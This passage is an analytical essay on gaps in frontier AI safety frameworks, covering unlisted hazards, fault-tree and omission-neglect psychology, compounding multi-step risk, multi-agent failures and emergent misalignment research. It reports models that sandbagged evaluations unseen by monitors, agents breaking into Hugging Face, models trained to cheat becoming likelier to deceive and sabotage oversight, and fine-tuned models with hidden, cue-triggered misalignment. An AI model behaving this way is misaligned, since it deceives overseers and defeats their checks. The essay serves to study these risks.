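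The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest value to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument, but admitted that nobody has much idea what the right value is. Smaller official numbers do not solve this problem. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. At that level, practically all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the physicists made a mistake.

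The formula applies to AI if A means that the tests worked and the list omits no serious hazard. Let P(X | A) be the 0.2% from the earlier example. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A is false, and that a catastrophe would then follow in one case out of ten. The first term is 0.18%, the second is 1%, and the total is again about 1.2%. An unlisted risk of 1% could therefore mean that the list is probably complete, with a modest chance of a serious omission.

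With the one in 1,000 figures, however, the correction to 0.2% would be a negligible one in a million. Ord and colleagues say that their method matters mainly when the stated risk is extremely low. Anyone who uses it against AI developers therefore has to argue that a flaw is much more likely in a list of AI hazards than in a published physics paper. This is a judgement about AI that the formula doesn't supply, but it seems reasonable. Collider physicists could work from tested theories and astronomical observations, whereas AI developers are listing the dangers of a technology that changes every few months, and most of their frameworks contain no commitment to look for unknown dangers.

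A second argument can reduce the risk of error if it does not depend on the first. Physicists made three such arguments that black holes at the LHC would not be dangerous. Theory suggests that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and any danger would already have been seen from similar black holes made by cosmic rays. If that argument also failed, the survival of very dense stars would imply that black holes grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. There would be a danger only if all three arguments failed. In AI, a second laboratory that repeats the biological and cyber tests can catch the first laboratory's mistakes, but it gives no independent evidence that those were the right hazards to test for.

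### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have had to deal with risks missing from their assessments for decades. They estimate the chance of a serious reactor accident with a probabilistic risk assessment, which sets out the sequences of failures that could damage the core and estimates how often each failure occurs. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants plant operators and its own staff to handle the uncertainty in these assessments. Some of the uncertainty is about numbers, such as how often a valve sticks, and some is about which model to use, such as for how a pump's seals behave when they lose cooling. Uncertainty about sources of risk that the assessment leaves out is called "completeness uncertainty".

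A risk assessment may have known gaps. A nuclear plant might have no earthquake assessment, or its engineers might have modelled accidents in a running reactor but not in one that is shut down. Other sources of risk are missing because nobody has recognised them.

When an operator knows that its assessment leaves out a risk, it has three options. It can extend the assessment to cover that risk. It can narrow the decision so that the missing risk no longer matters. For example, an operator without a shutdown assessment can exclude from the decision any equipment that would be needed in an accident during shutdown. Or it can show that the missing risk is too small to affect the decision. Location is sometimes enough to show this, as with avalanches at a plant in the middle of a desert. Otherwise, engineers make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the risk and check whether it would change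 the decision.

None of these methods works for sources of risk that nobody has recognised. For those, Drouin and colleagues point to other measures, such as safety margins and a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. For example, if an engineer makes a vessel stronger than the calculations require, it can withstand some extra pressure from causes the engineer did not foresee.

AI developers know about many of the hazards their frameworks omit. OpenAI, for example, knows that it has no threshold for radiological weapons or mass persuasion. Under the nuclear approach, it could not leave these hazards out just because they are hard to test. It would have to either show that even a pessimistic estimate of the risk would not change the decision to release a model, or limit the release to uses where the hazard does not arise.

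AI developers would find this harder than reactor operators do. Nuclear engineers can draw on long records of pump failures, while a pessimistic estimate of persuasion risk might be high enough to rule out every release. A developer can also require a model to be well below the biological threshold, but this margin protects against an unlisted hazard only if the hazard depends on some of the same abilities. Margins don't cover everything in ordinary engineering either. Collman and colleagues note that older, thicker-walled pressure vessels can still fail through brittle fracture, in which metal cracks suddenly.

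### Anthropic's completeness claim

Anthropic's March 2025 policy required the company to defend the completeness claim. As Collman and colleagues quote it, the policy called for "a compelling case" that no threat model the company had left unevaluated represented "a substantial amount of risk". Other developers promised less. OpenAI's first framework covered the scenarios the company "could reasonably envision", and Google DeepMind wrote of "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm.

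Collman, Rogero and Brewer published their criticism through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, though they write in their own names. They think AI research is very likely to end in disaster on the scale of human extinction, but their argument about the frameworks does not depend on this. They want developers to estimate the total risk to society from all sources, including ones nobody has thought of, and to stop when that risk outweighs the expected benefits.

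They object first that Anthropic's claim concerns each threat model separately. Suppose there were fifty unlisted hazards, each with a 0.02% chance of causing a catastrophe. A company could truthfully say that none was a substantial risk, but their combined risk would be about 1%. To rule this out, Anthropic would have had to make its case about all the unevaluated threat models together.

Collman and colleagues also object that the claim had an obvious counterexample. In the same policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said it did not yet understand the ability well enough to include it in its commitments. They reply that an estimate with an upper limit on the risk would have been a good reason to leave persuasion out, but a lack of understanding provides no such limit.

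This second objection may be unfair. The sentence they quote appears under an instruction to map threat models "for each capability threshold". Anthropic may have meant only that when it assessed the biological threshold, for example, it would not miss an important route to a biological attack. Persuasion would then fall outside the claim. But on this reading, Anthropic was not claiming that its list of thresholds was complete, so a clean result would offer less reassurance about risks outside those thresholds.

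Anthropic's current rules for Risk Reports do not require that case, but they do require the company to explain how it chose its threat models, analyse the risk that remains in each after safeguards, and assess overall risk. The overall assessment is close to what Collman and colleagues asked for, though the rules do not require a number or a separate estimate of unlisted hazards.

In the first of these reports, Anthropic described the risk from sabotage by its own models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It called the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel weapons low, "with substantial uncertainty". Its overall assessment was that risks were low "for each of our priority threat models" and that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. The company based this assessment on those four categories, apart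 from one added caveat that its progress might speed up less careful developers.

Anthropic argues in the same document that concentrating on a few risks produces better safeguards, which often carry over to other risks to some extent. If so, the unlisted risk is lower than it would otherwise be, but Anthropic doesn't say by how much. Verbal ratings such as "very low" and "low" don't help either, because they can't be added to estimate the total risk.

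### Would the numbers only be guesses?

An obvious objection to Collman and colleagues is that nobody knows how to estimate these risks. A company that announced a 1% risk from unknown hazards would have made the number up, with a financial interest in making it low, and readers might mistake it for a measurement. A precise-looking total could then give more false reassurance than saying that the total is unknown. Ord and colleagues' difficulty with P(X | not A) suggests that better mathematics would not solve the problem.

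Collman and colleagues want companies to publish risk estimates, even though they accept that the numbers would be guesses. They would accept even the statement "We estimate a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated". They argue that a rough guess is still informative because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 2% or a 0.2% chance. If outsiders attacked the figure, the company would have to defend an assumption that nobody can currently see. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, adds that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert opinion, because they must make a choice and doing nothing is one of the options.

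Developers are in that position whenever they decide whether to release a model. A company that adds up only the listed risks is in effect estimating the rest at zero, which is probably a worse guess than 1%. When Anthropic chooses which threat models to prioritise, it already sometimes makes a rough estimate of the expected damage from each one by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability.

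But a guess may be too vague to settle the decision. If experts put the unlisted risk between 0.01% and 10%, and the listed risk is 0.2%, the total lies between 0.21% and 10.2%. A company could defend releasing a model if the total were 0.21%, but hardly if it were 10.2%. Publishing a single number from the middle would hide the disagreement, so it would be more honest to publish the range and the reasons for it.

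Even a range that wide can help a company decide where to focus its effort. Perfect tests for the listed hazards would lower the total by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the experts think the unlisted risk is probably higher than that, the company's next researcher might do more good by looking for missing hazards or strengthening safeguards that do not depend on the list than by improving the existing tests.

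## Why would anyone read "no threshold crossed" as "safe"?

A result of "no threshold crossed" misleads only people who forget that it doesn't cover unlisted hazards. Psychologists have studied a similar mistake since the 1970s, beginning with an experiment about cars that won't start, though it isn't obvious that anyone would make it here, because developers usually state the limit.

### The car that would not start

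A fault tree is a diagram that groups the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use it to judge how likely a complicated system is to fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how changing the tree's shape affects people's judgements.

Their full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was labeled "All other problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and divided them among the branches. Other students did the same with a pruned tree that lacked three of the six named branches. The psychologists warned every group in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

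If the students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The first pruned tree left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief, which the full-tree group had given a total of 39%, so "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%. The table gives the results, which come from *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), a later account by the same team, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein.

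| Who judged | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | n/a |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | n/a |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first pruned group, only about 6 of the 39 percentage points went to "all other problems". The rest went to the branches students could still see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

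The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as everyone else. They did a little better than that suggests, giving "all other problems" about half the weight they should have, compared with 30% and 37% for the two student groups. But only 16 mechanics saw the pruned tree, so the difference may be due to chance.

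The right-hand column comes from the guesses of the people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The experiment shows that people's estimates depend on what the diagram includes, but not which group's estimates were more accurate.

A second study repeated the first result and also found that people with a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason at all. They judged the total risk to be lower because causes were missing from the tree, which is the same mistake as assuming a model is safe because it passed the tests on a list.

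### Why unlisted causes get too little weight

A general explanation came from Tversky and Koehler in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning the strength of the evidence for it that a person can bring to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is:

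P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s stands for support. A vague description usually has less support than the specific possibilities it covers have together when they are listed. Suppose someone is asked where an AI catastrophe would come from, and gives the listed hazards a support of 6 and "some other hazard" a support of 2. The other hazards then get 2/8, or 25%. If the question names four of those other hazards, and each has a support of 1.5, together they have 6 and get 6/12, or 50%, even though the dangers are the same.

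In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also included appendicitis and two other diagnoses. The doctors with the short list put 50% on "none of the above". Those with the long list put a total of 69% on the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. Being reminded of the alternatives lowered the probability doctors gave gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

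The effect also influenced what care people recommended. The researchers gave 148 medical students in Toronto the case of a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. Half read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", which doesn't normally require a brain scan. The other half read the same sentence with four disorders affecting the brain added. In the first group, 20% recommended a scan, compared with 32% in the second.

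Both groups had read that many diagnoses were possible, just as everyone in the car experiment had read that the categories were probably incomplete. These general warnings did not remove the effect. This is probably the most useful finding for AI, because frontier safety frameworks contain the same general kind of warning. Anthropic's statement that its policy is not comprehensive is true and prominent, but it doesn't bring any particular danger to mind.

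Naming a danger can also make people overestimate it. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four averages added up to 164%, and each was higher than the rate in the medical literature. Slovic and colleagues describe how leading researchers in recombinant DNA told the public about remote risks from newly created organisms and soon regretted it, because the discussion made hypothetical dangers seem real. A fair argument for short lists is therefore that a long list of speculative hazards might mislead people in the other direction.

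### Do people have good reason to trust the list?

People might reasonably give unlisted causes little weight, because whoever drew the fault tree presumably included the main causes, just as OpenAI presumably lists the most serious hazards it knows about. Relying on an expert's choice in this way isn't necessarily a mistake.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, confirmed the original effect and compared this explanation with two others, availability and ambiguity. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was and, in separate tasks, observed which causes people could think of and how people sorted causes into categories. Their subjects had clear ideas about what makes a fault tree credible, but credibility explained none of the underestimation. The broad problem was availability, meaning that people gave too little weight to causes that did not come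 easily to mind. Ambiguity made it worse where people could not tell which branch a cause belonged to.

I am cautious about applying that last result to AI. A fault tree in a psychology experiment has little authority, whereas a list of AI hazards comes from the company that built the model, and the EU's list overlaps with it, so readers' trust in the list could matter much more. If the list-makers deserve that trust, it would be reasonable to give unlisted hazards little weight. A study of AI would therefore have to separate the effect of trusting the list from the effect of forgetting the hazards it omits.

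Another rival explanation is that people start by giving every item on a list an equal share and then don't adjust enough. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports five studies that support it. An equal share is about 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, no matter how many causes "all other problems" covers. This can't easily explain all of the car experiment's results, since students put only 14.0% and 22.7% on "all other problems", both below an equal share. But it does suggest that people give unlisted hazards less probability when they are grouped into one item than when they are listed separately. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject, although even top experts in decision analysis showed it.

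### Noticing that something is missing

Psychologists have studied a related effect, omission neglect, mainly in shoppers, who often judge a product as if its description were complete.

*Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment in which 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers then took the comments away and asked which features matter most in any bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four that the other group had read about. The comments had influenced their idea of what makes a good bicycle in general. Similarly, someone who learns about AI risk mainly from system cards might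 come to think that AI safety consists of biology, cybersecurity and a few other subjects.

The same research found several things that reduce the mistake. The 18 students who knew most about bicycles showed no significant preference for the features they had just read about. People also did better if they thought about their criteria before seeing the product, or if they compared it with another product described by different features. Such a comparison is easy to make in AI. Anyone who reads OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* alongside Google DeepMind's framework will see that harmful manipulation is on only one of the two lists.

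Clearly pointing out the gap also helps. Harvard Business Review's *Missing product information doesn't bother consumers as much as it should* describes experiments on information that sellers deliberately withheld. In game theory, a rational buyer assumes that a silent seller has something to hide. Participants were much more forgiving, unless someone strongly flagged the omission.

Readers who notice a gap may still be falsely reassured. According to *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026), people who realise that information is missing often fill it in by inference, and then feel more certain than they should. A customer who sees that a system card doesn't mention mass persuasion might assume the developer checked for it and found nothing.

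These effects also vary with circumstances unrelated to the subject. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) reports four experiments with 476 people in which a good mood made participants more alert to missing information about a product. The first experiment induced this mood with a word-association task that used words like "kittens". If something so small can change the result, nobody should expect laboratory percentages to hold for a regulator reading a system card.

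### Reasons inside organisations

Organisations may read too much into "no threshold crossed" even when the people in them understand its limits. Three reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence from psychology.

It is easier to report which side of a threshold a model falls on than to explain a doubt about its safety. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's launch summary for GPT-6 Astra, reports in a few words that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but takes three paragraphs to report that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, has become less useful for monitoring the model. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing. OpenAI adds that the problem appeared mostly when testers had told the model to evade monitoring, and that in general Astra broke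 fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Crossing the threshold obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, whereas on the loss of monitorability OpenAI writes that "we take the trend seriously" and that it is still investigating. A journalist with room for one sentence would probably report the threshold crossing. But OpenAI included the loss of monitorability in its own summary, so this example also counts against the idea that companies report only passes and fails.

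A clean result can also shift the burden of proof to whoever objects. When a hazard is listed, doubt alone can slow a company down. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release before it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, partly because of the Hugging Face breach. Under OpenAI's criteria, someone worried about an unlisted hazard would first need a causal pathway to severe harm and a way to measure it. Anthropic's demand for a positive argument shifts the burden away from objectors, but only for the hazards on its list.

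Compliance may also be useful as a legal defence. California can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a company that ran every test in its framework and then caused harm through an unlisted hazard could at least argue that it had kept its promises. Its lawyers would have a reason to present "no threshold crossed" as proof of care. This is an inference from the rules. It would take court cases to show how well the defence works, and company records to show whether it affects how executives read their own tests.

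### How developers word their results

Developers' own documents from 2026 mostly avoid treating "no threshold crossed" as "safe". When OpenAI explained on September 1 why it could release Astra, it wrote that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release under our Preparedness Framework". The last four words limit the claim to the framework. OpenAI's 2025 phrase "the areas tracked" set the same kind of limit.

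In the launch summary two days later, OpenAI calls Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", better aligned and harder to jailbreak, in each case compared with an earlier model. A model can be safer than its predecessor and still be dangerous, so these claims are weaker than they may sound. The summary gives no result for the other two Tracked Categories, biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement, and refers readers to the full system card. It doesn't name any hazard that OpenAI left untested.

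Since Astra crossed a threshold, these documents show how OpenAI words a decision to release a model with safeguards, not how it reports that no threshold was crossed. Anthropic came closer to reporting that in its first Risk Report, where it found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for novel weapons. It did not declare the model safe, and it limited its overall assessment to its "priority threat models", much as OpenAI limits its claim to its framework.

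Both companies qualify their claims, and neither calls its model simply "safe" in these passages. They say where their claims apply, but readers have to work out for themselves what the claims don't cover. The medical experiments suggest that naming two or three of the missing hazards would work better. OpenAI would lose very little by adding a sentence such as "we have no threshold for mass political persuasion or radiological weapons", since it has already made both decisions in public.

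Readers might take "no threshold crossed" to mean "safe" if the qualifications disappeared when other people repeated the claims. A headline has no room for "under our Preparedness Framework", and neither does a customer's procurement form. It is only a guess that journalists drop the qualifications, but someone could check fairly easily by collecting a year's clean results, finding the news reports on each one, and counting how many kept them.

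### How much of this applies to AI?

There seems to be almost no direct evidence that decision-makers misread AI thresholds. The experiments concerned cars, patients and consumer goods, and none asked a minister, regulator or executive to interpret an AI system card. The closest real case is probably the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI attributed the lack of monitoring there to underestimating the model, which is a different error from forgetting that a list is incomplete.

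The experimental findings may apply here because the same pattern appeared across quite different topics, among professionals as well as students, and despite general warnings. There is also evidence from outside the laboratory that people take less care when they are partly protected. Slovic and colleagues point out that dams and levees encourage building on flood plains, so floods become rarer but the average yearly loss grows. People there took less care, whatever they believed about the levees.

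However, the people whose judgement matters most for AI often work under the conditions that reduced the effect. Technical staff at a regulator know the subject, can decide in advance what they want to know, and can compare several companies' documents. They also have longer than the 90 seconds Sanbonmatsu's students had with the bicycle. AI is also unusual in that many people already have vivid dangers in mind that no framework lists, if only from films. Availability could then make them more worried than they should be, and a clean result might only partly correct this.

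I suspect this mistake is common among people who see a clean result briefly and second-hand, such as customers, investors and most politicians, and less common among specialists. A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could give officials a system card for an imaginary model that had crossed no threshold. Half would get a version with a general sentence about the limits of testing, and the other half would get one that named four hazards nobody had tested for. Both groups would estimate the total risk and decide whether to allow the release. If their answers were about the same, the claim that people take a clean result as evidence of overall safety would lose much of its support.

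## How can a danger arise that no single capability test would show?

Suppose that causing a certain harm takes five steps, and a model succeeds at each step 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). A later model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes all five about 59% of the time. The success rate at each step has grown by half, but the chance of causing the harm has grown more than sevenfold (1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6).

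A developer that tested the five abilities separately would see only five moderate improvements. If it set each threshold at 95%, the later model would be below all five but could still cause the harm more often than not.

The sevenfold rise depends on the steps being independent. If a model that manages one step always manages the others, a 60% chance of success per step is also a 60% chance overall, and the danger grows only by half. Most real tasks probably fall between these two cases. If the model can't do a step at all, such as one that requires physical work, the overall chance of success stays at zero until a person does that step.

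An attacker who can repeat a failed step makes the total much higher:

| Success at each step | All five steps, one try each | All five steps, up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 30% |
| 60% | 8% | 72% |
| 80% | 33% | 96% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.5% |

With three tries at each step, the model that looked fairly harmless at a 60% success rate per step completes all the steps in nearly three cases out of four. So a tester who allows only one attempt can badly underestimate a danger whose steps are easy to repeat.

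Testing every combination of abilities is impractical. Twenty abilities make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At one day per test, the pairs would take more than six months and the triples more than three years. The developer would have replaced the model several times by then. Experts can skip the combinations that look harmless, but then they rely on their own idea of what is dangerous, as they did when they wrote the list.

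Testing the whole task avoids the multiplication because it measures the 59% directly. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns whole tasks of this kind, namely complete attacks on well-defended targets. Such a test works if testers have named the task, can run it safely from start to finish, and give the model the tools and repeated attempts a real attacker would have. Nobody can responsibly run a biological attack to the end, so testers have to examine the stages separately and judge how they would combine. For an unlisted hazard, nobody has chosen a task to test.

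### Do new abilities appear without warning?

The same arithmetic helps to explain a dispute that began in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they were right, a developer might find no sign of a dangerous ability in one model and then find it fully developed in the next.

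Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps were a "mirage" produced by how researchers scored the tests, as summarised in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024). The table above shows how this could happen. As success at each step rises from 40% to 60% to 80%, success at the whole task rises from 1% to 8% to 33%. A tester who gives credit only for finishing the task therefore sees a sudden jump from almost nothing, even though scoring each step would show steady improvement.

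The dispute isn't settled. The 2024 paper's counterexample is a retrieval problem that a transformer (the design behind most language models) can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. No change of scoring would make that ability appear gradually, but one specially chosen problem doesn't show how often practical skills appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that smoother measures remove some of the jumps and leave others. For example, when researchers train the same model from different random starting points, the results can fall into two separate groups.

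Even where the mirage argument holds, it is little reassurance to safety testers. Many harms happen only if a whole task succeeds, so the chance of harm can rise steeply while the abilities behind it improve smoothly. Because those abilities improve smoothly, testers can predict the rise by measuring the steps of the task and extrapolating, but for an unlisted hazard they don't know which steps to measure.

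### Combinations of models and agents

The five abilities can be split between models. Suppose one model succeeds 95% of the time at three of the steps and 20% of the time at the other two, and a second model has the opposite strengths. Alone, the first completes the task about 3% of the time and the second less than 1%. Someone who gives each step to the better model succeeds 77% of the time. In this example, even testing each model separately on the whole task would have made both look safe.

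Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, criticized the first version of Anthropic's policy, which defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model". She objected that several models, each below the threshold, might exceed it together, and that people could misuse a combination of models that had each been shown to be safe. A model can also gain ability after its tests, when somebody connects it to new software or gives it more computing time for each answer. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, and OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold now explicitly covers a model with tools. But that threshold still describes what one model can do, and a developer has little control over which other companies' models its customers use alongside its own.

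Kasirzadeh suggested building simulators to predict how models would interact, but warned that the results might not carry over to the real world and that simulators should not be the only safeguard.

More complicated problems arise when models are agents, which act on their own over many steps, and interact with one another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. They distinguish three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete, such as sellers in a market, may collude.

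None of these requires a badly behaved agent. If two agents faithfully serve companies whose interests clash, their obedience doesn't prevent the conflict. Small errors can also build up as agents pass work along. If each of 30 agents in a chain handles a message correctly 98% of the time, each will look highly reliable when tested alone, but the message will reach the end intact only about 55% of the time.

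Hammond and colleagues also consider whether a group could have abilities or goals that none of its members has, as a termite colony builds a mound that no termite could build alone. In one of their examples, a social network's moderation bots gradually shift users' political views, although each bot is told only to increase engagement or filter unwanted posts. They call this part of their report quite speculative. They knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a group with goals of its own, but they wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

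Tests for such effects are expensive because they require running many copies of a model at once in an environment realistic enough to be informative. They may also require information about other companies' agents that a developer can't get.

Later work has strengthened the theory more than the evidence from real use. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formally proves that two agents can each be safe on every possible input when run alone and still be unsafe together, meaning that some agent at some point calls a program from a set defined as dangerous. This rules out any general guarantee that a system of individually safe agents is safe. However, the proof relies on agents constructed for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often ordinary agents would be unsafe together.

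*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites simulations in which agents based on language models colluded without being told to, conformed to their peers, or set off chains of failures. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, cautions that a failure in a controlled test may not be common among deployed systems. The evidence so far mainly shows what could happen, which is a good reason to test agents together but a weak basis for estimating the risk.

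### Emergent misalignment

A model can also become dangerous because its behaviour changes while its abilities stay much the same. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the best-known example, which researchers found by accident. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI were studying how well models understand their own habits. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing models further on a small, specialised set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples contained a programming request and an answer with a security flaw, and nothing in the data indicated that the code was flawed.

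The model wrote insecure code. When the researchers asked it to rate itself out of 100, it gave the security of its code 15 and its alignment with human values 40. The low scores made them suspicious, so they asked it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. Then they asked it harmless questions, such as what it wished for or what a bored person might do. In its answers, it wrote about killing and enslaving humans and recommended taking expired medication.

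If the researchers had stopped at the napalm question, which resembles a test for a listed hazard, they would have missed the problem. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) later found something similar in *An Emergent Mirage*. After they fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, it gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but testing it with a standard set of harmful requests revealed no strong sign of the change.

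Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment" and described it in *Nature* in January 2026. The fine-tuned models gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did.

The team used several controls to find out what had caused the change. To test whether fine-tuning had simply weakened the model's safeguards, they compared it with models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Those models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often. In another control, the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for educational purposes. Models trained on these examples appeared normal, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the flaws in it.

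*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to advice. The team generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect. The results were similar for a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

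These datasets were deliberately bad. When Wang and colleagues used natural data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight. A developer who carelessly includes a few bad examples is therefore unlikely to make a model broadly misaligned, but might make it misaligned in narrower ways.

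### How much the effect varies

The strength of the effect differs enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items from the same field as the training data. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible:

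shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that went from 50% to 75% would score 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Control models, trained on the same questions with good answers, stayed near zero.

Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method changed only part of the model, so it may have been hard to alter that way rather than resistant to bad data. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

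Most studies of emergent misalignment test models with the same small set of questions, often just eight. In one study of eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, although discriminatory behaviour had shifted by an average of 0.18. Fine-tuning on bad mathematics also produced a rate of 0.00, while deception had shifted by 0.31. The models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of cases before fine-tuning, so the shift of 0.31 is a smaller absolute rise than it may seem. Still, anyone who used only the standard questions would have concluded that neither dataset did any harm.

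Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk showed the smallest shift of the eight behaviours, with no model averaging above 0.176. This result measures what models will say, so it isn't interchangeable with a test of what they can do, which is what a capability threshold concerns. But it suggests that a developer who watched only the weapons questions would be looking where this kind of change is hardest to see.

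### Misalignment that appears only on cue

The standard questions can also fail to reveal any misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers told it they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when they said they were bored on a road trip.

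They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%. When they added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 25%.

This casts doubt on some of the earlier reassuring results. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. Dubiński and colleagues gave their models up to 10,000 and could still bring it back with prompts that resembled code. They also repeated the educational control with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and found significant misalignment when the questions contained cues from the training data, so the stated good intention had kept the misalignment from showing up in answers to ordinary questions but had not removed it.

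Other reassuring results may have the same weakness. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models whose fine-tuning data was half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Five showed negligible misalignment and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. Mixing in the chat data may have prevented misalignment in those five models or confined it to questions that resemble the bad advice. Only a test that includes such questions could distinguish between these explanations.

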